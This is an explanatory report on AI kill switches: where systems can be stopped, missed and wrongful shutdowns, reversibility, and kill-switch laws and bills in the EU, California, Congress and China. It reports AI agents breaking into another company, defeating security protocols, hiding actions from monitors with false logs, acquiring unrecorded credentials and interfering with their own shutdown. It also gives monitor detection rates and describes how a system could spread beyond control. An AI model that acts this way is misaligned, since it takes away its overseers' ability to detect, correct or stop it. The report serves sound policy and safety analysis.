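# Mandated AI kill switches, their risks of abuse, and reversible agent design

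## What is an AI kill switch, and what can it switch off?

An AI kill switch is any control that lets people stop an AI system in an emergency. The name comes from machinery. A factory may have one lever that cuts power to every machine on the floor, and refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when a measurement passes a set limit. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an organization using the switch to quickly shut down whatever it believes is contributing to an ongoing harm. In AI, though, the phrase usually covers a set of controls held by several companies. The Stanford legal scholar Eran Kahana, quoted in Hall's *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, prefers to call it "an ecosystem of actions".

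Lawmakers began to consider kill switches seriously in 2026. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a statement from his office, California congressman Ted Lieu said they are needed because AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making payments or running transport systems. Two events that summer strengthened the case. In June, a US government order led the developer Anthropic to take two models offline, and in July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hall reports that by mid-September an Anthropic co-founder was raising the idea of mandatory kill switches.

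### The parts of a running system

Suppose a furniture maker uses AI to buy its timber, screws and packaging. The AI is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference.

The furniture maker sends requests over the internet to a hosted service and has no copy of the model itself. The developer keeps the weights on computers that it owns or rents, performs inference there and sends back the results. If the developer had published the weights for anyone to download, the model would be an open-weight model, and the furniture maker could run it on its own machines. Most of the proposed rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Laws identify these by computing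 power, cost or revenue.

A model cannot buy anything by itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, uses email as an example. A model asked to send a message only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. An agent is a model connected to such a program, given tools such as a browser and a payment account, and allowed to work through a task in many steps. The furniture maker's agent checks stock, compares suppliers' prices, places an order and pays. It gets into each of those systems with credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account. Because the program is ordinary software, Perez observes that ordinary measures, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, will stop it whatever text the model produces.

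### Six places to stop it

In the mildest kind of stop, the model's provider restricts one user's account. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls over models already in service, describes the usual escalation, in which the provider first slows a customer's requests and then suspends the customer. If the furniture maker is suspended, its agent gets no more answers from the provider's model, but other customers are unaffected. The provider can lift the suspension as easily as it imposed it. The purchasing program keeps running, though, and may continue almost without interruption if it can also call a second provider's model.

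A provider can also leave the account open and take away one capability. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists this among the graduated measures that regulators would have to consider. For example, Perez describes automatic filters that Anthropic placed in front of Claude Fable 5, which sent requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. A purchasing agent would seldom run into such a filter, and the provider can loosen or remove it at will. But the capability is still in the model's weights, so a user who gets around the filter regains it.

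The furniture maker's own controls act mostly on the agent's tools and credentials. Civic's *Revocation and Kill Switch*, documentation for a product that manages what agents may do, gives the example of an agent that can no longer delete calendar events but can still read and create them. The furniture maker could likewise block payments and let the agent go on comparing prices. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product with broader controls from MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

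Cutting off an agent's credentials does not always stop it immediately. Okta, a company that manages digital identities, has a manual kill switch for agents, in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its access tokens. The agent then gets no new tokens, but those it already holds work until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. Until then, the purchasing agent could keep placing orders. It may also have given parts of the job to sub-agents with their own credentials. Under the legal and technical framework for agents proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), withdrawing one credential would invalidate every credential derived from it. This helps only with credentials somebody knows about, and Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white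 paper, that an agent may hold accounts and tokens that no human has on record.

Stopping inference is a much larger step because it takes the model away from everyone who uses it. Only those who run the model can do it. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Monique Bhargava explains that customers can't stop the model themselves because the machines are no longer on their premises, and that some companies now ask their vendors for a contractual right to stop it. Restarting is simple as long as the weights survive. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights and telemetry, which is data recorded automatically about how a system runs and how people use it.

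Even then, some activity can continue in a service built to survive breakdowns. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, traffic can move from the disabled region to another, a copy of the model can restart elsewhere, and actions the system has already started through its tools can run to completion. The features that keep a bank's software running during a failure also make it harder to shut down deliberately.

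The computers are the layer below inference, and they often belong to a data-center operator that neither built the model nor uses it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown at this level as fairly straightforward, provided the system is confined to data centers. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation similarly told Hall that a local shutdown comes down to unplugging a cable, but a worldwide one is close to impossible. One reason is that running a model takes far less computing than training it. As Colgan and colleagues note, the sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to see than those that could have trained it. Unplugging a shared machine also stops the work of any other tenants until it restarts.

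The last resort is to cut the building's electricity, which a utility or grid operator controls. Colgan and colleagues rank this last among their responses because it is the least precise and the most expensive. It may also fail, since data centers in two recent events lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. If the building does lose all power, every service in it stops, but the model's weights stay on the disks and the model can run again once the power returns.

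An open-weight model changes who holds these controls. If the furniture maker had downloaded its model, it could stop inference on its own computers, but the developer could not stop anything or recall the other copies in circulation.

Narrow stops do the least damage but require the most information. To suspend one account, someone has to know which account is causing the trouble. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, an order would require knowing where the incident comes from, which control would halt it with the least disruption, who has that control and how to reach them, and how to check afterwards that the stop worked. Much of this depends on traceability tools, meaning logs, agent identifiers, customer identity checks and chip location checks that link AI activity to a person, a firm or a place. If these records are missing or false, the blunter controls may be the only ones available.

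### A duty, a power and a disposition

In political debate, "kill switch" can mean the technical ability to stop an AI system, a developer's or operator's legal duty to maintain that ability, or a public authority's legal power to make them use it. People who agree that AI needs a kill switch may therefore want different things. A law can impose the duty without granting the power, or grant the power without imposing the duty. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure, but Perez finds that it gives no public authority any power over that button. South Korea has something close to the reverse. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of a central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but the ministry in charge can only recommend that companies adopt the shutdown function. Lieu's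 bill contains both a duty and a power.

There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing depended on the type of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, somebody usually had a practical means of intervening, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were usually missing. These figures suggest that a duty to build a kill switch would do little about deepfakes, and that a power to order a shutdown would often fail with robots because there would be no means of carrying it out.

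The remaining sense is an AI's own readiness to be stopped, which researchers call corrigibility. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) distinguishes this from the switch. The ability to halt a process is part of the environment where the process runs, as an emergency button is part of a factory, while corrigibility is the AI's disposition to accept correction from outside. A law can require a button, but Perez argues that it cannot create that disposition by declaring it, and that a stop should therefore rely on controls the agent cannot alter.

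An agent can also be too ready to shut down. In one case that Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent had no reliable way of checking who was entitled to stop it.

### Two errors

A missed shutdown is a failure to stop a system that should have been stopped. A wrongful shutdown is the stopping of a system that should have been left running, whether by mistake or for an improper purpose.

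Perez illustrates both errors with an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of one in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly can also hurt people, because an abrupt stop may throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Making a stop easier to use also makes it easier to misuse, so a designer who worries about only one of the errors will tend to produce more of the other.

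For the furniture maker, a missed shutdown might mean that the agent pays forged invoices all weekend. A wrongful shutdown might begin when monitoring software flags a rush of pre-holiday orders as fraud, or when a competitor files a false complaint with the model's provider.

### Two kinds of reversibility

How much harm either error does depends on what people can put right afterwards. It is easy to confuse whether a shutdown can be reversed with whether the agent's actions can be reversed.

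A shutdown is more reversible the easier it is to restore the system. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes its quarantine as "fully reversible" and says an administrator who blocks an agent by mistake can restore its access in seconds. If someone destroyed the only copy of a model's weights, the model would have to be trained again. Even a quick restoration doesn't undo the effects of the shutdown. If a factory ran out of screws while its agent was blocked, restoring the agent would not recover the lost production.

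Whether an agent's own actions can be reversed is a separate question. The purchasing agent can cancel an order that the supplier has not yet shipped. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, or one of equal worth, at acceptable cost. Sending money to a swindler who then empties the account is an example. Other cases fall in between and call for a compensating action, a later step that makes up for something nobody can literally undo, such as giving a refund or reselling surplus timber. Perez gives the harder example of an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Unwinding the trades is slow and costly, and the owner never gets everything back. Switching the agent off at that point recovers none of the money, even though the shutdown itself can be reversed.

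A safe stop leaves the systems the agent was working on in a usable state, so its timing matters too. A chemical plant that loses power in the middle of a reaction can release the gas its operators meant to contain, so plants shut down in a fixed sequence. Perez sees a similar problem in agents, which leave behind scheduled tasks and half-delivered instructions. If someone halts the purchasing agent after it has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the payment, the agent may pay again when it restarts.

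## What do laws and bills require developers to build?

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor California's law on frontier models requires developers to be able to shut down their models. The European Union has passed a law requiring a stop control in some AI systems, but the requirement does not apply until the end of 2027. Most other measures are proposals from the second half of 2026.

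| Measure | Must anyone be able to stop a system? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Only particular outputs and accounts | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Yes, for the costliest models | Never became law |
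| California SB 53 (2025) | No | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (July 2026) | Yes, for large commercial services | Proposed |
| AI Emergency Button Act (September 2026) | Yes, for advanced models sold in the US | Proposed; one senator blocked it |
| California's risk-containment protocols (November 2026) | Yes | Recommendation only |

### Duties in the EU and China

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it while it is running. Those people must be able to notice malfunctions, override the output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

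Article 14's reference to a safe state comes close to requiring a safe stop, so a button that simply cut the power might not be enough. The Act requires providers to enable this oversight only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It sets no time limit for halting a system and leaves such details largely to technical standards.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use. One list in the Act covers uses such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and running critical infrastructure. Another covers AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and toys. The furniture maker's purchasing agent is on neither list, but software the same company bought to sort job applications would be high-risk. Capability alone doesn't make a frontier model high-risk. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models,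 which require testing, security and incident reports but no stop button.

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Once the duty applies, a provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

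China already imposes a narrower duty. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a company that finds its service producing illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, the company must take steps such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or ending the service. Complying requires the ability to cut off particular outputs and accounts, but not the ability to stop a whole model.

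### Full shutdown in SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed a much broader duty. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." At first, covered models would have been those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy or derivative, such as a retrained version, that the developer controlled. The developer had to describe in advance the conditions in which it would do this and, when shutting down, consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off the machines that a customer was using to train or run a model, so they could have stopped a model that its developer could not or would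 not stop.

Earlier drafts had alarmed people who publish open-weight models, because they seemed to make developers answerable for copies on other people's computers. The final text covered only copies "controlled" by the developer, so a developer that had published its weights needed to be able to stop only the copies it still ran. Developers could comply with this duty, but a "full" shutdown could have left any number of other copies running. The bill tried to address that danger before release by prohibiting developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties.

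The main fine was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to $10 million if the computing cost $100 million. For later violations, the limit rose to 30 percent. The fine applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer with no working switch might have avoided it if neither occurred.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing, as CalMatters reported, that it would curtail innovation. In his veto message, he objected mainly to the choice of models. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection is an argument against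 shutdown controls themselves, and both apply about equally to the 2026 federal bill, which also uses a $100 million threshold.

### What SB 53 requires beyond disclosure

Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, have heavier duties, including publishing a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature, describes the requirements as "focused largely on the public reporting" of capabilities, uses, risks and incidents.

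The law goes somewhat beyond disclosure. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. A developer that promised a shutdown procedure in its framework and then let it lapse could face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company decides whether to promise one, because the law requires the framework to cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but not any ability to shut a model down. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims.

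A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without having a quick way to stop its model. The law requires it to report a loss of control that injures someone, but not to prepare a way to end the incident.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 9917, would require that preparation. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face intrusion became public. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, supported it because, he said, no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut down one that malfunctions (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

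The bill would bind companies through a regulation. It gives the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 90 days from enactment to write a rule, and it requires the Secretary to return to the rule every year. Under the rule, a company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the technology;
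- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses certain risks;
- shut the technology down.

The bill defines "red-teaming" and "small business concern" but not "shut down", the last item. Since stopping inference is a separate item, shutting down presumably means something more. It might include halting any further training, as a full shutdown did in SB 1047, or ending the agent programs connected to the model. The regulation would have to settle what shutting down includes and how quickly it must happen. The bill's duty to maintain these abilities has no equivalent of SB 1047's "promptly", so a control that took three days to work could arguably satisfy it.

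The U.S. House of Representatives bill contains a longer list of graduated measures, which the Secretary must consider but need not impose. A company might have to be able to slow inference, limit users' access, reduce the computing power available to the model, disable one capability, suspend the technology or shut it down. The last measure is to move an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This would help customers the most. For example, a hospital whose software relied on a suspended model could switch to last year's version, provided someone had kept it ready. The Secretary must also consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

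The agency would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, so companies might not get its advice until three months after the mandatory rule. The bill sets no compliance date for companies, and the regulation could allow them more time.

A company that lacked the required abilities could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum would be $20 million a day for violating the bill's provisions on emergency orders. The Secretary would set the amount based on factors such as the gravity of the violation, the company's good faith and whether it reported itself.

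The bill also includes a grace period. A minor violation, or a technical defect that results in a violation, does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, since one that tested its switch, found it broken and repaired it in two weeks would pay no penalty. But the clause does not distinguish between faults found in drills and faults found in emergencies. A company whose switch failed when it was needed could argue that this too was a technical defect, and that it had 30 days to fix it.

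The bill does not require drills. The government would have to audit whether a company had carried out an emergency order, but companies would not have to show in advance that their controls work. The regulation might add such a requirement, but without one, companies could meet their duty with a written procedure that nobody has tried.

Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and an AI system hiding its actions from monitoring. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the intrusion into Hugging Face occurred during an internal evaluation, so the company might have argued that it had nothing to report.

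### Which companies the bill would reach

The bill defines a covered technology as an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

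OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly meet these conditions. The bill can also cover companies that did not develop the models they offer. A cloud provider that resells access to other companies' models would qualify if it earned enough from them. A software firm whose popular coding assistant runs on another company's model might also qualify, but it would probably need a contract with its supplier to meet the duty to stop inference.

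It is harder to tell whether the federal bill covers a company that offers its AI free in an app and earns its money from advertising. The bill counts gross revenue "from such technology", and there is no obvious way to decide how much of an advertiser's payment comes from the AI. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting all of a developer's revenue. A large company with a small AI business could therefore be subject to SB 53's heavier duties but fall outside the federal bill.

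A developer with nothing on sale would not be a "covered entity" either, however capable the model it ran internally. For a company that already qualifies through its products, the duty to stop inference extends to any covered technology "of such covered entity", which seems broad enough to include its unreleased models. Covering these models matters because, according to Roll Call, OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

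Whether a model meets the computing threshold depends partly on the price used for computing, which the bill leaves open. Meta reported in 2024 that training the largest version of its open-weight model Llama 3.1 took about 30.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. That comes to about $62 million at $2 an hour, well below the threshold, but about $108 million at $3.50 an hour, enough for the model to be covered. Because the bill uses the prevailing price, a model could also drop out of the definition as computing became cheaper.

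The other choice is which computing to count. The bill refers to the computing used to develop a system, which is arguably broader than that used to train it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported that the final training of its V3 model, also from 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A developer might pass the threshold on its total spending even if its final training run fell far short.

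These thresholds could also change, because the Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year afterwards, considering the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology and its relevance to national security. This partly addresses Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, since the Secretary could extend the duty to a cheap but dangerous model. But readers can't be sure from the text which companies the law would bind a year after it passed.

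### Open-weight releases

The bill would not cover most open-weight releases. A file that people download and run on their own machines is not a hosted service, and it probably does not count as a "similar mechanism" either. A developer that only publishes weights is also unlikely to earn $500 million from them.

A company that publishes a model's weights and also sells hosted access to it is in a different position. If it earned enough, it would have to be able to "shut down such technology", and the bill does not limit this duty to copies under the company's control. Taken literally, the duty would be impossible to meet after release, so it would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. The more natural reading is that the company must be able to stop only the copies it runs, a limit that was explicit in SB 1047. The Secretary could adopt that reading in the regulation. The Secretary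 must consider how companies make their weights available when updating the definitions, so the drafters evidently foresaw the issue.

Each of the other companies that host an open-weight model would be subject to the bill only if it reached the revenue threshold on its own. Fifty hosting firms could each earn $20 million a year from the same model, for a total of $1 billion, without any of them being subject to the bill.

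The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers a covered technology solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. This hardly matters at the present thresholds, because few organizations could earn $500 million from a technology without any commercial use. It would matter more if the Secretary lowered the revenue figure, since a university could then run a very large model without maintaining a switch. Ordinary open-weight releases would gain little from the exemption, because most of their licenses allow commercial use.

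The bill would thus mainly bind large companies that host their own models, which are already the best placed to stop a model. Anthropic took two models offline in June without any such law. For these firms, the bill would likely help by making the ability to stop a model compulsory and more precise, so that a company could suspend one dangerous user without cutting off everyone else.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

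Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler duty in September 2026. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch. The company, not the federal government, would decide whether to use the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy worried that a model able to improve itself might, in the worst case, escape effective human control.

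Kennedy had little support. The day before he brought the bill to the floor, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties expected none of that week's three AI proposals to advance. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". On September 16 Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

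Paul objected mainly that an open-ended mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the software that analyzes prescriptions. He also told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor without first hearing from people who work in it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could mean further delay.

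The complaint about breadth is fair when a mandate has no clear limits, but thresholds like those in the House bill can address much of it. A medical practice that earns far less than $500 million from its prescription software would not have to build anything. It could still lose the software if the company supplying the underlying model used its own kill switch, so Paul's doctors have more reason to worry about a kill switch being used than about having to build one. The procedural complaint is harder to answer because the House bill, though far longer, leaves so much to a regulator.

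Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything. If Congress doesn't pass his bill and the House bill before the current session of Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### California's risk-containment protocols

Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown duty in September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, when he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and cases of AI agents working to defeat security protocols. Among other things, he asked a group of experts how companies and the state could ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous model before it does more harm. The group included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced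 Study.

California's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. It recommends requiring companies to develop verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models if necessary, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a statement from the governor. It also recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

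The word "verified" is important because SB 53 lets a company choose what to put in its own framework, and H.R. 9917 does not require proof before an emergency that a switch works. A verified protocol would presumably involve an outsider checking that the company can do what it has written down. California has begun to set up a system for such checks. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Outside checks are most useful for controls that a company rarely uses, such as a shutdown of every model at once, because everyday operation does not reveal their faults.

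The report is also broader than SB 1047, which covered only the most expensive models. It calls for baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that a law limited to those models would overlook dangerous smaller ones. Applying a shutdown duty to every developer would address that objection, but it would also raise Paul's question again about how far such a duty should extend, since a two-person company adapting an open-weight model for dentists may not need the same protocol as OpenAI.

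The recommendations are not legally binding until the legislature acts on them. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.

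## Would a mandated switch stop a dangerous AI system?

A mandated switch would probably stop a dangerous model that runs only on computers its developer controls, if someone notices the danger in time. It would do much less to stop copies that other people hold, and many of the worst scenarios involve such copies.

Experts sound as if they disagree partly because they have different situations in mind. Vermeer, talking about a system in a known place, told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, called an AI kill switch "more of an aspiration than a reality". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the metaphor because so many interconnected technologies are involved.

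### Shutting down a hosted model

Suppose the developer of the furniture maker's model decides to withdraw it immediately. Customers' requests first reach a gateway, a program that checks each customer's key and forwards the request to one of many servers. The servers may be in several countries, with a complete copy of the weights at each site. The fastest step is to make the gateway reject every request for that model. Customers who use the gateway then lose access within minutes, however many servers there are.

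The servers are still running, though. A large job that a customer submitted the night before may still be in the queue, and the developer's staff may have tools that access the servers directly. To end those uses too, the developer has to stop the servers. If an engineer turned them off one at a time, they might be replaced, because management software automatically starts a new server when one stops responding, which is usually a sign of a fault. The engineer has to change the setting for how many copies should be running in every region. Developers already do this when they retire old models, but with months of notice rather than in an emergency.

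Some developers also sell their models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Those platforms have their own gateways and customer accounts, so closing the developer's gateway doesn't cut off access through them. Each cloud company has to withdraw the model as well. A willing company might do so after one phone call, but an order addressed only to the developer could leave the model available on the other platforms.

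Privately licensed models are even harder to stop. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, trains it further for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or the hardware. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It would keep running even if the developer used every switch it has.

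Even after a complete shutdown of its model, an agent may continue with another provider's model. Whether that matters depends on where the danger came from. If a fault in the first model made the furniture maker's agent misbehave, the replacement model may behave well. If a criminal told an agent to extort money, the replacement model may continue the job unless it refuses such requests.

The agent's credentials also remain valid after the model is stopped. Colgan and colleagues point to signs from tests that agents have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about, and finding these could take far longer than stopping the model.

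### Noticing the danger and deciding to act

Detection may be the weakest part of the process. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, describes automated monitoring that flags suspicious behavior, holds up risky actions and alerts people. Axios reports that in ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring caught 8 attacks every time, 12 in only some trials and 20 in none. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figures don't measure how often monitoring misses ordinary misbehavior. But they suggest that a capable system could do harm for some time before anyone thought of stopping it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed.

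In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent feeds its operator false logs for weeks, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. More generally, they list four reasons why the people closest to a system might fail to stop it:

- the developer is unwilling, for commercial or legal reasons;
- the developer is unable, because the system is acting on its own;
- the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it;
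- people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

Multiplying the probabilities of these four events as if they were independent would be a mistake, because a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. In some tests, models have also interfered with their own shutdown.

Even when nothing interferes with the switch, a developer may hesitate to use it. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because shutting down a system disrupts operations and weakens the developer's competitive position. Nitzberg said that the people in charge might also have to decide before they have all the information. Requiring developers to build a switch makes one available but doesn't solve either problem.

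### Open, stolen and foreign copies

Open-weight models are the clearest example of models that their developers can't stop. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, a cluster large enough to be fairly conspicuous. The published weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a single server with eight high-memory chips can run them. If V3 turned out to be dangerous, DeepSeek could stop its own hosted service, remove the download page, and change the license for later downloads, but people who had already saved the weights could keep running them.

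Theft can put a closed model in the same position. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. A thief who wanted to use stolen weights secretly would be even harder to deal with, because the developer might not know that the copy existed. The developer's switch would still work on its own copies, but not on the stolen one.

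A shutdown duty no longer protects against a model once it has been stolen. Someone then has to find the machines running it and persuade or force their owners to act. This is easier if the thief rents computers from a large cloud company, which can close the account. It may be impossible if the thief owns the machines and hides what they are doing.

National borders also limit what a mandated switch can do. A US law can bind a US developer, including the servers it runs overseas, but it has little power over a foreign company running its own model at home. Countries that host few frontier developers, such as the UK, face the same problem. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The title refers to the objection that a British switch would offer no protection from systems created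 in the United States. That is a good reason not to rely on a British switch alone, but one could still be useful because British hospitals and banks run AI that could go wrong.

Before a government can act on a foreign system, it also has to know whose it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly attributing the attack proved to be a key need in shaping the international response.

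If officials know which building a system is in, they can try to cut it off from outside. Colgan and colleagues consider disconnecting its network before its electricity. Officials would have to reach many private companies to block every path, and a single missed connection could let the system continue. A court could order the data center's operator to shut down the machines, but that would take time.

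Disconnecting a data center from the power grid is a less dependable way to shut it down than it used to be. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on their backup generators during a heatwave, to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) describes on-site generation changing from a backup into a permanent source of power for AI data centers. At such a site, the operator would have to shut off the power from inside.

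All of these measures depend on the system staying where it is. Colgan and colleagues caution that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. If an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, the shutdown is unlikely to work.

### RAND's options against a rogue AI

If an AI had already spread around the world and threatened human survival, governments might consider much cruder measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data center, so his pessimism about global options is not evidence against ordinary kill switches.

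One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. But walls weaken the pulse considerably, and Vermeer thinks nobody can know its effect on real data centers without detonating a weapon. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate. The pulses could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option, and that if people know which machines to target, cutting power to those machines would probably be better.

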